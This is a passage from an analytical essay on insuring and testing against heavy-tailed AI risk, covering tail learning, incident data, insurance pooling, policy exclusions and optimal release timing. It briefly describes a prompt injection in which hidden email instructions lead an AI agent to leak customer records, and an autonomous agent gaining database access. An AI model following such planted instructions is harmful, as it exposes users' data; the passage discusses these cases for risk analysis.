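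A decision may need far less data than an accurate estimate does. The company in the earlier example bought protection now because it gave even odds to tail indexes of 2 and 1.2. It should wait instead if it becomes at least 69% sure that the index is 2. If the index is 2, about seven losses from the same distribution will make it that sure on average. The company can learn from these losses only after they occur, though it is better off if they happen to others.

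### A tail that shrinks within a decade

Weitzman thought that people must learn slowly about the tail of climate change because climate disasters are rare. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, tested this in a simplified version of DICE, with a planner who learns from the temperature each year. Warming above the preindustrial level, $T_t$, follows

$$T_t=\beta_1T_{t-1}+\beta_2\log_2\frac{M_t}{M_B}+\nu_t,\qquad \Delta T=\frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_1}.$$

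Here $M_t/M_B$ is the ratio of greenhouse gas to its preindustrial level, $\nu_t$ is random weather with a standard deviation of 0.11 degrees, and $\Delta T$ is the eventual warming if greenhouse gases double. The planner knows everything in the equation except the strength of the climate's feedbacks, $\beta_1$. The planner's prior for $\beta_1$ is normal, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

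Dividing by $1-\beta_1$ turns these thin-tailed beliefs into a heavy tail. A feedback $\beta_1$ of 0.65 implies 2.8 degrees of warming, 0.8 implies 4.8, and 0.9 implies 9.7. For very large $x$, the chance that warming exceeds $x$ falls only in proportion to $1/x$, which is a tail index of 1. Kelly and Tan cut the distribution off at 26.8 degrees, so the mean is finite.

By Bayes' rule, each year adds $T_t^2/0.11^2$ to the precision of the planner's beliefs about $\beta_1$, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Precision starts at 59, and the first year adds 44. Kelly and Tan call learning "partial" when the planner can reject values of $\Delta T$ more than 1.5 degrees above the current estimate. Averaged over the initial beliefs, partial learning takes 9 years at 99% confidence and 15 years at 99.9%. Learning the true value to within 5% takes 85 years.

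Ruling out the tail takes less data than estimating the value precisely, because the tail is further from the truth. If the true value is 2.76 degrees, the planner has to distinguish a feedback of 0.65 from one of 0.77 to reject the tail, but from one of about 0.67 to estimate the value to within 5%. The first gap is about seven times as wide, and the amount of data needed falls with the square of the gap. In this case, the probability the planner assigns to warming above 4.26 degrees falls from 16.5% to 1.3% after five years, and to 0.02% after ten. The tail index remains 1 throughout, much as the Student-t tail in Weitzman's model remains heavy after any finite number of observations. But the probability in the tail shrinks, and once there is a ceiling on warming, the planner's best policy depends mainly on that probability.

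An uncertain planner who does not expect to learn emits 38% less in the first year than one who is certain of the central estimate. If the uncertain planner expects to learn, the reduction is 19%, so expecting to learn halves the extra early effort. For a more patient planner, who gives future damage more weight, the figures are 47% and 36%, so expecting to learn removes only about a quarter of the extra effort.

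*The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk* (Hwang, Reynès and Tol, 2017) also found that a planner who can learn makes smaller early cuts in emissions than one who can't. Learning reduces these cuts most when the heavy tail would otherwise increase them most. An earlier version, *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed uncertainty*, described learning as relatively slow and partial, so early action can fall even when much of the uncertainty will remain. A heavy tail is therefore a reason both to act early and to expect that good news will later allow less action.

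These results depend on the planner being able to correct mistakes. Kelly and Tan leave out tipping points and irreversible damage, and say that learning would reduce early action by less if the planner could not make up for emitting too much. Learning also takes longer if the truth is bad, 90 years or more for the most extreme values. The cutoff for the tail moves with the estimate, so a planner who rules out the tail may still face a disaster. If the true value is 5 degrees, after about 16 years the planner rules out only warming above 6.5 degrees.

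The planner in the climate model learns quickly because the same equation describes ordinary and catastrophic years, so even a mild year provides evidence about extreme warming. A planner who could learn only from disasters would have to wait for them. To learn as quickly about AI, a developer would need a frequent, harmless measurement with a stable and well-understood connection to large losses. So far, the evidence about AI consists mainly of claims and incident reports.

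### What claims and incident records show

Insurers have paid for few losses that they attribute to AI. The insurer Allianz Commercial found that AI would not rank among its industry's top 20 causes of loss (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). The cases it was tracking could cost insurers about $100 million in total. But many AI losses are recorded under headings such as cyber or product liability, and most insurers have no system for finding them (Hinton, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, 2026). A low total may therefore reflect poor labelling as well as small losses.

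Resilience (2026), a cyber risk company, recorded no losses from attacks specific to AI, such as malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, in the first half of 2026. Ransomware accounted for 5.8% of claims and 73% of losses, so the average ransomware claim cost about 44 times as much as the average of its other claims. The share of losses that came through vendors fell from 33.5% to 2.3% in a year. When a few large events dominate losses, half a year of claims can give a misleading picture of the next half-year.

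Public incident databases contain more cases but less information about how much harm each one caused. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that the initiative's tracker rates severity on ordered scales for ten kinds of harm. These scales rank one incident above another but do not show whether it was twice or a thousand times as bad, so nobody can estimate a tail index from them. The databases also depend on what people choose to report, a bias that *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges.

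Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The worst cases became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. Trout and colleagues consider their incident data too noisy, and the period covered too short, for strong conclusions. The report's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider its warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

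Even if both trends are real, we can't conclude from them whether AI is becoming safer. With the Pareto losses used earlier, a fall in the tail index from 2 to 1.1 raises the mean loss from 1,000 to 5,500, which would more than cancel an 80% fall in frequency. Nobody has enough data on AI losses to detect such a change in the tail index.

### Borrowing a tail from cyber losses

Cyber insurance has a longer record. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) found over 150 events with more than one victim in claims from 2020 to 2024, and tested whether the numbers of victims fit a power law. They generated artificial samples from the best-fitting power law, and 52% of these fitted worse than the real data. They would have rejected the power law if fewer than 10% had. The fitted tail index is 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about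 5.5 times as rare.

The paper estimates that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the sample, with losses of about $200 billion, should happen once every 206 years on average. It presents this as reassuring because natural disasters of that size are more frequent. But with an index below 1, frequency falls more slowly than size rises, so the reassurance does not extend to larger events. Dividing the paper's loss figures by their return periods gives about $0.5 billion a year for a $2 billion event, $1 billion for a $200 billion event and $2.2 billion for a $2 trillion event.

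The estimate is also fragile. When Henderson and colleagues resampled their data, the return period of 206 years had a standard deviation of 621 years. They could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. Their data also measure harm in victims rather than dollars, and the paper cites evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If total losses grow as the 0.7 power of the number of victims, a tail index of 0.74 for victims becomes 1.06 for dollars, and the mean dollar loss is finite.

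Some researchers borrow loss data directly from older technologies. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting with known losses, for example from conventional warehouse robots, and adding a small chance $\varepsilon$ of an extreme loss from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose $\varepsilon$ and the tail index, and revise them as data arrives. An insurer can calculate with this model, but the experts' choices can determine the result. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) more cautiously uses losses in neighbouring fields only to check that the scale of its scenarios is plausible, and does not estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

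### Do old losses and near misses describe new systems?

All these methods assume that the next loss will come from the same process as the previous ones. Trout and colleagues doubt this for AI agents, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, and loss models fall behind. Srivastava proposes that test evidence should expire on a set date, or sooner if the developer changes the model, tools or permissions on which it depends.

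Suppose that the relevance of a loss halves every eight months, roughly the time that Trout and colleagues give for a cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use. If losses arrive at a steady rate, the whole record provides no more information than about one year of fresh losses, however long insurers keep it. Insurers would therefore need about 140 tail losses a year to tell a tail index of 1.2 from 1. Automated tests are less affected because a developer can repeat 46,000 of them after each change.

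Some facts about the tail can be learned without observing any losses. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once. An insurer can measure this concentration now and learn from it that losses may arrive together, but not how likely such a defect is.

Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool reports of near misses, which are more common than losses. But counting near misses does not by itself lower the upper limit on the loss rate. Suppose a company records 46 near misses in a year and no losses. At 99% confidence, up to about 10% of near misses could turn into losses, or an average of up to about 4.6 losses a year. The company would get the same limit if it knew only that the year had passed without a loss.

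Near misses become much more informative when someone tests the last safeguard separately. If that safeguard survives 460 realistic attacks, it probably fails less than 1% of the time, so 46 near misses a year imply less than one loss every two years. Separate tests also make very rare failures easier to study. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attacks. A developer can check this with hundreds of trials of each safeguard instead of 46,000 trials of the pair. But Srivastava warns against assuming independence. If a single weakness defeats both safeguards, they may fail together as often as 1% of the time.

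A near miss also doesn't show how large the loss could have been. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that took two hours to gain read and write access to the database of an internal AI platform at McKinsey, the consulting firm. The incident exposed a weakness in the platform's security, but someone still has to work out what an attacker could have done next to estimate the possible loss.

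### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past losses consider only the first group, a mistake the paper calls the "Lucretius problem". Under the proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

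American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. For a 2024 data request, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind so that insurers could work out which policies they would have to pay claims on.

The simplest version of the paper's model adds up the losses $Z_i$ from a random number of events $N(t)$:

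$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}Z_i.$$

To use it, analysts need a distribution for $Z_i$, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. Leaving out a rare event can matter a great deal. A scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a loss of 10,000 adds 10 to the expected annual loss, but a 20-year record has a 98% chance of not containing it.

Scenario writing helps with timing because people can do it before any losses occur, but that also means there are no losses to check the underwriters' probabilities against. A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, and their formal analysis favours keeping the writers and underwriters independent. The method is probably better for identifying which losses would be large, and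 which protections would limit them, than for measuring a tail index.

### Published chances of catastrophe

Other estimates are single probabilities. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe in one of its scenarios, but this is not an overall forecast.

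These figures are chances, not loss sizes. A 10% chance of extinction isn't enough for an insurer to estimate how likely a $100 billion accident is, or for a developer to estimate how much of the danger will arise before its next round of tests. In the notation of the standing case, the figures are possible values of $p$, the chance that the danger is real. They don't determine the loss, $L$, or the exposure while waiting, $h$.

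The missing numbers can matter more than the disagreement about $p$. With a loss of 1,000 and the standing case's other figures, a company that puts $p$ at 5% or 10% should wait, and one that puts it at 75% should buy protection now. If the loss is above about 3,600, a company with any of these three estimates should buy now.

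## Should insurance be bought before the facts are known?

A company in the standing case could also wait and buy an insurance policy that covers the loss of 1,000 if the danger strikes before the news, and the 20 for late protection if the news is bad. This policy would pay out 6.9 on average. A company that cannot accept even a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 should prefer it to buying protection now, as long as the policy costs less than 10. Such a policy is hard to get for AI.

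### Does insurance replace protection?

Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so an owner with a fire policy gains less from a sprinkler. Courbage and colleagues describe a 1991 result in which the two can become complements if the sprinkler might not work. An owner with little insurance may then spend less on sprinklers, to have more money left if there is a fire and the sprinkler fails.

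Insurance compensates people for a loss, so they have less reason to spend money preventing it. But if the insurer charges less to customers who protect themselves, the discount encourages them to spend more. To see which effect is stronger, suppose someone has 100, may lose 80, and values wealth by its logarithm. The table shows the most they would pay to make the loss five percentage points less likely.

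| Insurance | Chance falls from 10% to 5% | Chance falls from 60% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Full, with a fair premium that reflects protection | 4 | 4 |
| Full, with a premium that ignores protection | 0 | 0 |

The protection saves 4 on average in both columns. Without insurance, a cautious person will pay more than 4 for protection against an unlikely loss, but less than 4 when the loss is likely, because they will probably suffer it anyway and be poorer still for having paid. Insurance with a discount for protection therefore reduces protection in the first column and increases it in the second. If the insurer cannot see the protection, it cannot offer the discount, and the customer has no financial reason to buy protection, which is what "moral hazard" usually means.

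Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, tested these relationships in a theory where people distort probabilities instead of the value of money, and found that the main results still held.

An AI catastrophe in any one year is presumably closer to the first column, which suggests that even well-priced insurance would reduce protection. But the table assumes that the buyer would bear the whole loss, and an AI company may not. Suppose an accident would cost other people 1,000 and the company has only 100 to pay them. Cutting the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% reduces the company's expected loss by 5 and the total expected loss by 50. If the company had to insure the full 1,000, at a premium that reflected its protection, it would save the full 50. Lawyers call this problem judgment-proofness, and Trout (2025), in *When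 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats it as one reason insurance can sometimes reduce harm despite moral hazard.

### News that arrives before the contract

Insurance works only while the parties are still unsure who will suffer the loss. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that risk-averse people might therefore pay to keep news from coming out before they have bought insurance.

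Suppose two farmers each have 100, and a flood will cost one of them 80. Each is equally likely to be the victim, and both have logarithmic utility. If they agree to share the loss, each ends up with 60. But if a forecaster names the victim before they sign, the other farmer has no reason to share, so one keeps 100 and the other is left with 20. Before the forecast, that gamble is worth only 44.7 to each farmer, so each would pay up to 15.3 to delay the forecast until they had signed. The theorem that free information cannot hurt does not apply here, because it assumes every choice stays open after the news.

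Hirshleifer noted that the conclusion changes somewhat if people can use the news to produce more or, as here, to lose less. Suppose a farmer who knows the flood is coming can spend 10 on sandbags. The table shows what each farmer's position is worth beforehand, assuming farmers who have already signed also share the cost of the sandbags.

| | Sandbags are useless | Sandbags save 20 | Sandbags save 40 |
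|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, no news | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| News, then no contract | 44.7 | 54.8 | 70.7 |
| Contract, then news | 60 | 65 | 75 |

If the sandbags save 20, the forecast makes the farmers richer in total, but each is still worse off if it arrives before they sign. If the sandbags save 40, early news is better than no news. Signing before the forecast arrives is at least as good as the other options in every column. Hirshleifer considered it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news comes out, in which case the news does no harm. This assumption is safer for shares or wheat than for AI losses, since few AI insurance policies are on sale.

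Private information is also a problem. If only one farmer has heard the forecast, he will sign only if it predicts that he will suffer the loss, so the other farmer should be suspicious of his offer. An insurer has the same reason to be wary of a developer that has run its own tests and wants a large policy quickly.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask for evaluations and simulated attacks and to use the scores to set premiums. An insurer needs such tests to charge better-protected developers less, but each result that comes in before the contract is signed also removes some of the risk that the developer could have insured. The two parties can avoid much of this conflict by treating the developer's safeguards separately from the uncertainty about the danger itself. The insurer can inspect the safeguards before signing, and the contract can set how the premium will change if later research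 shows that the danger is real.

### Paying before the danger or during it

The date of payment also affects whether prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, leads people to spend more or less on prevention. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, found that prudence tends to reduce prevention when people pay in the same period as they face the loss. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that it increases prevention when they pay one period earlier.

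Suppose protection lowers the chance of losing 80 out of 100 from 55% to 45%. It saves 8 on average, so someone indifferent to risk would pay up to 8. Someone with logarithmic utility would pay at most 5.1 out of the same 100, because paying would leave them with even less if the loss happened. They would pay up to 8.9 if they paid a year earlier out of a safe income of 60, which is also their average wealth in the year of danger. Prudent people want more money in the period when they face the risk, and early prevention raises their expected wealth in that period using money from a safe one.

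Eeckhoudt and Gollier's result is about losses with a probability near one half. Less likely losses are different because protection against them also reduces the variance of wealth. When the protection lowers the chance of loss from 10% to 5%, it saves 4 on average, and the same person would pay up to 6.3 for it in the year of the danger. They would pay up to 7.3 a year earlier, out of a safe income of 94, which is again about their average wealth in the year of the danger. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, found that a prudent person protects more than a risk-neutral one as long as prudence is below a threshold, which depends on how much the protection reduces the variance, compared with the skewness of the loss.

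Safety research before a release fits Menegatti's model, and monitoring a system in use is closer to Eeckhoudt and Gollier's. For a rare loss, prudence is therefore a further reason to spend early, but other risks can weaken that reason. Courbage and colleagues report that a prudent person spends less on early protection if their income in the first period is also uncertain, and more if the extra uncertainty comes later. A start-up unsure whether it can raise money this year has a reason to postpone safety research, even if its managers are very cautious.

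### Why pooling fails

An insurer cannot remove a loss, but it can usually combine many of them so that the average is predictable. This works badly for heavy-tailed losses, because a single claim can exceed all the others put together. For $n$ independent Pareto losses and a very large total $x$,

$$P(L_1+\dots+L_n>x)\approx n\,P(L>x).$$

The pool exceeds $x$ mainly when one of its members does. Suppose the insurer wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. With a tail index of $\alpha$, pooling $n$ policies multiplies the capital needed for each one by about $n^{1/\alpha-1}$. (For an index above 1, this is capital beyond the average loss, which the premiums pay for.)

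| Tail index | Capital per policy in a pool of 100, compared with a single policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 times |
| 1.5 | 0.2 times |
| 1.2 | 0.5 times |
| 1 | the same |
| 0.8 | 3.2 times |
| 0.65 | 12 times |

The last row is in the middle of the range Chen and Wang report for cyber losses. An insurer whose losses had that tail would need twelve times as much capital per policy with a hundred customers as with one.

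Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, build on a stronger result from another paper, which shows that sharing independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean makes a loss above any given size more likely, not just the most extreme ones. For example, suppose two companies each face a loss with a minimum of 500 and a tail index of 1. Alone, each has a 10% chance of losing more than 5,000. If they split the total equally, each has an 11.5% chance. In the market that Chen and colleagues model, companies with such losses may swap them whole but never share them. They can still gain by passing losses to outsiders who have none of their own and can tolerate more risk. Companies whose losses have a finite mean prefer to share them.

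Real losses have a finite mean because something eventually limits them, but if that limit is high, a small pool may still not help its members. If no loss in the last example can exceed a million, the average loss is 4,300, so members of a large enough pool would almost never owe more than 5,000 each. But the chance of owing more than 5,000 falls below the 10% that each company faces alone only once the pool has about 3,500 members. The first hundred companies would therefore gain nothing by joining, even though every company would gain if thousands joined.

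*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) describes a trap of this kind among insurers. When losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, each insurer may refuse to cover catastrophes or to share them through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. This can happen even when the market has enough capacity to spread the risk fully. The paper suggests that a central agency could coordinate the sharing. Such an agency would be little help to an industry with only a few members.

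Insurers can make pooling effective by limiting what each policy pays. With a tail index of 0.8, a minimum loss of 500 and a limit of 5,000, the average claim is about 1,960. An insurer needs about 3,000 of capital beyond the average claim to back a single policy, but only about 500 per policy in a pool of 100. But the 16% of losses above the limit are only partly insured.

Policy limits do not help if everyone claims at once. Suppose a shared AI model has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs every customer 1,000, and customers lose an average of 10 in other years. The fair premium is about 20, but in a bad year the insurer owes 1,000 on every policy, whether it has sold a hundred or a million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the general result. If $q$ is the chance of a common failure, then as the pool grows, the variance of the average claim approaches not zero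 but $q(1-q)$ times the squared difference between the average claims in bad and ordinary years.

Customers who know this may not trust the insurer to pay, and a low premium is a poor bargain if it leaves the insurer unable to pay in a year when everyone claims. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that demand may then fall when an already low premium is cut further, and that the absence of a market can be a stable outcome.

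### What AI policies cover and exclude

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers openly cover some of the more ordinary failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes after training. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's of London market, began offering cover in April 2025 and emphasises hallucinations (false output) and wider AI liability. Coalition offers help after deepfake attacks, and other insurers concentrate on intellectual property or autonomous vehicles.

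These findings come from insurers' public statements. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they call the result an upper bound. Under a stricter reading of the contracts, fewer threats would count as covered.

According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents is in older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Suppose someone hides instructions in an email, and an AI agent follows them and leaks customer records. A cyber policy might cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but a court could have to decide whether the attack qualifies. Insurers may be charging too little for such risks. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

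Insurers have begun to remove this unintended cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. Cyber insurance changed similarly after the 2017 NotPetya attack, when Lloyd's required insurers to state whether property policies covered cyber losses. A company relying on an old policy may therefore have some AI cover today and lose it at the next renewal.

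Leung and colleagues use six tests to judge whether a private insurer can cover a risk. The loss should be accidental, and the insurer should be able to estimate its chance and size. Losses should be largely independent of each other, and the worst possible loss should be limited. The premium has to be acceptable to both the insurer and the customer, and the customer should not be able to cause the loss on purpose or have too much reason to be careless.

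Different AI risks fail different tests of insurability. An agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out has a weakness that attackers can reliably exploit, so a loss is hardly an accident. Leung and colleagues say such an agent needs better controls before it needs insurance. Exaggerating a company's use of AI to investors fails the test on deliberate acts, as any other fraud would. Short records and rapid changes in the technology make the chance and size of losses hard to estimate.

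Leung and colleagues consider one problem new: losses are not independent, because many customers rely on the same few models. An insurer may be able to manage a very large claim from one customer, but one supplier's mistake could produce claims from thousands. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, but think cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data, testing standards and catastrophe models. Trout and colleagues propose other arrangements for the largest losses, which this cover would still leave out.

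### Pools, backstops and mandates

Trout argues that governments should require the companies that develop the most advanced AI models to insure against catastrophes, and should encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The mandate would not cover routine accidents, because customers and competition already punish companies for those. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk and no outside inspector would be involved.

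The results on pooling are a problem for this plan, because a few developers with similar systems and heavy-tailed losses gain little by insuring one another and may lose if the mean loss is infinite. The stronger argument for a mutual is that each member would have a financial reason to inspect the others. Most of the money to cover a catastrophe would have to come from outside the mutual, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

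Catastrophe bonds are one source of money for insurance payouts. Investors receive interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster occurs. They buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on their other investments, but an AI catastrophe might. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Investors might then lose money on their shares and catastrophe bonds at the same time, so they would want a higher return for taking that risk.

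A government can cover larger losses than private insurers because it can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many taxpayers and years. Trout and colleagues point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which terrorism insurance collapsed, construction froze and airlines could not fly. They want a government backstop for AI in place before any comparable event. The main objection is that a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. The government can reduce this problem by charging for its guarantee and making developers pay the first part of any loss, but it then has to price a risk that private insurers could not.

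Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, considers three objections to a mandate: that nobody can price the risk, that insurers would become a powerful lobby, and that insurance would crowd out direct regulation. The first seems the most serious. An insurer that underestimates the average loss tenfold will offer only a tenth of the right discount for protective measures. Critics of regulation by insurance also cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but would also face less pressure to inspect well. A mandate therefore works better alongside safety rules than in place of them.

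### What an early policy cannot do

A company that buys insurance early gets a price based on today's uncertainty and cover for a loss that strikes before the news. It may also get advice and inspections that it could not easily arrange alone. The price lasts as long as the contract specifies, which for many commercial policies is a year. If bad news arrives in that year, the company is insured until renewal and then faces a higher premium or an exclusion. Unlike an ordinary annual policy, the policy at the start of this section also covers that renewal risk, because it pays for late protection.

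Limits matter even more when losses are heavy-tailed. Take the Pareto losses used earlier, with a minimum of 500 and a tail index of 1.1, and suppose a policy pays up to 10,000. The policy covers 96% of losses in full, but about two thirds of the expected loss is above the limit. The company bears that part until its money runs out, and then the people it has harmed bear the rest.

Money also cannot replace everything. Courbage and colleagues treat health separately from wealth because nobody can buy a substitute for it. A payment after a death may support the family, but no payment can help if a catastrophe kills the beneficiaries or leaves them nothing to buy.

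Insurance does not reduce the value of early protection to society. With a tail index of 1.1, waiting costs 29.4 on average and protection costs 10. A fair policy changes who pays the 29.4, but the total cost falls only if the insurer persuades the company to protect itself.

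## How much should be learned before release, and how much after?

An insurer that inspects a developer's safeguards will probably ask for tests before release. But testing costs money and delays the product, so the developer must decide when to stop. Okumoto and Goel proposed a rule for when to stop testing ordinary software in 1980. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit them with the first cost-benefit analysis of the problem.

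### When to stop testing

Suppose a program contains $a$ faults on average, and testers find each of them at a rate of $b$ a week. After $T$ weeks, they should have found $m(T)=a(1-e^{-bT})$ faults. Fixing a fault costs $c_1$ before release and $c_2$ afterwards, and each week of testing costs $c_3$, which can include the cost of delay. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, give the total expected cost over a product's life of $t$ weeks as

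$$C(T)=c_1m(T)+c_2\big[m(t)-m(T)\big]+c_3T.$$

The cost is lowest when

$$ab\,e^{-bT}=\frac{c_3}{c_2-c_1}.$$

The left side is the number of faults testers can expect to find per week after $T$ weeks of testing. The right side is the number they must find for another week to pay for itself.

For example, suppose a program has 100 faults, $b$ is 0.05, and testing costs 10 a week. A fault costs 1 to fix before release and 11 afterwards. (Huang and Lyu report that the later cost is usually about ten times the earlier one.) Testers find five faults a week at first, which saves 50 a week, so testing is worthwhile. After 32 weeks they find only one a week, which saves 10, and the developer should release the program with about 20 faults still in it. If delay costs a further 40 a week, the developer should not test at all.

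Testers on real projects also miss faults. In one project that Huang and Lyu analyse, testers removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, and the known total later rose to 358. In another, testers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks, and the known total reached 188 after three and a half years.

If fixing a fault after release costs 101 instead of 11, the developer should test for 78 weeks instead of 32. Each tenfold rise in the extra cost of fixing a fault after release rather than before adds 46 weeks.

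| Extra cost of a fault after release | Weeks of testing | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 20 |
| 100 | 78 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 124 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 262 | 0.0002 |

In every row, the faults left at release have an expected extra cost of 200. Testing time grows only with the logarithm of the loss because each week of testing removes the same proportion of the remaining faults.

As a result, a heavy tail changes the release date much less than it changes the expected loss. Suppose the extra cost of a fault has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 5. With a tail index of 2, the mean is 10 and the developer should test for 32 weeks. With an index of 1 and losses capped at a million, it should test for 70 weeks, and raising the cap to a billion adds only eight weeks. But if the mean is infinite, even a one in a million chance of a remaining fault gives release an infinite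 expected cost, so the developer should never release the program.

The logarithm depends on the generous assumption that dangerous faults are as easy to find as ordinary ones. Suppose the program also has one fault that costs 10,000 more to fix after release, and testers find it at a rate of only 0.001 a week. The developer should now stop after about 83 weeks. By then fewer than two ordinary faults remain, but there is a 92% chance that the dangerous one remains too. Another week of testing costs 10 and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000.

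More of the same testing protects poorly against such a fault, and a better test may be worth far more. Huang and Lyu extend the release model to cover new testing tools, which a developer should buy if they save more in later repairs than they cost. In the example, a tool that finds the dangerous fault ten times as fast would be worth at least 4,800, because the chance that the fault remains after 83 weeks would be 44% instead of 92%.

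### Slow adoption while no disaster comes

A software company can usually fix a fault after release, though doing so costs more, but society may be unable to withdraw a technology that many industries depend on. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly such a technology should spread when people learn about its dangers over time.

In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability $\mu$, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ a year. When it does, a sector using the technology has a chance $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people become more optimistic:

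$$\dot\mu=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

Let $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$. Damage after a disaster is $\delta$ times $Q_N$, and society discounts the future at a rate $\rho$. If $\delta$ is at least 1, a sector should adopt the new technology once

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

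The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the annual chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, and the brackets contain the present value of what the sector would then lose.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years before the disaster if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The table shows the results of their formula for these numbers.

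| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors adopting, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, although people learn less each year as the remaining doubt shrinks. Expected damage is proportional to the chance of a disaster, so each time that chance halves, the technology becomes acceptable in sectors where it could do roughly twice as much damage.

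The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier but takes longer to reach every sector. One reason is that its damage grows with its capabilities. Damage also continues forever in a sector that is stuck with the technology. The present value of that damage is 71 times the first year's damage if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The loss from delay is small compared with the future benefits.

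This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If society could free the stuck sectors after 20 years, the multiples would be about 17 and 20, and the faster-growing technology should spread sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth favours faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

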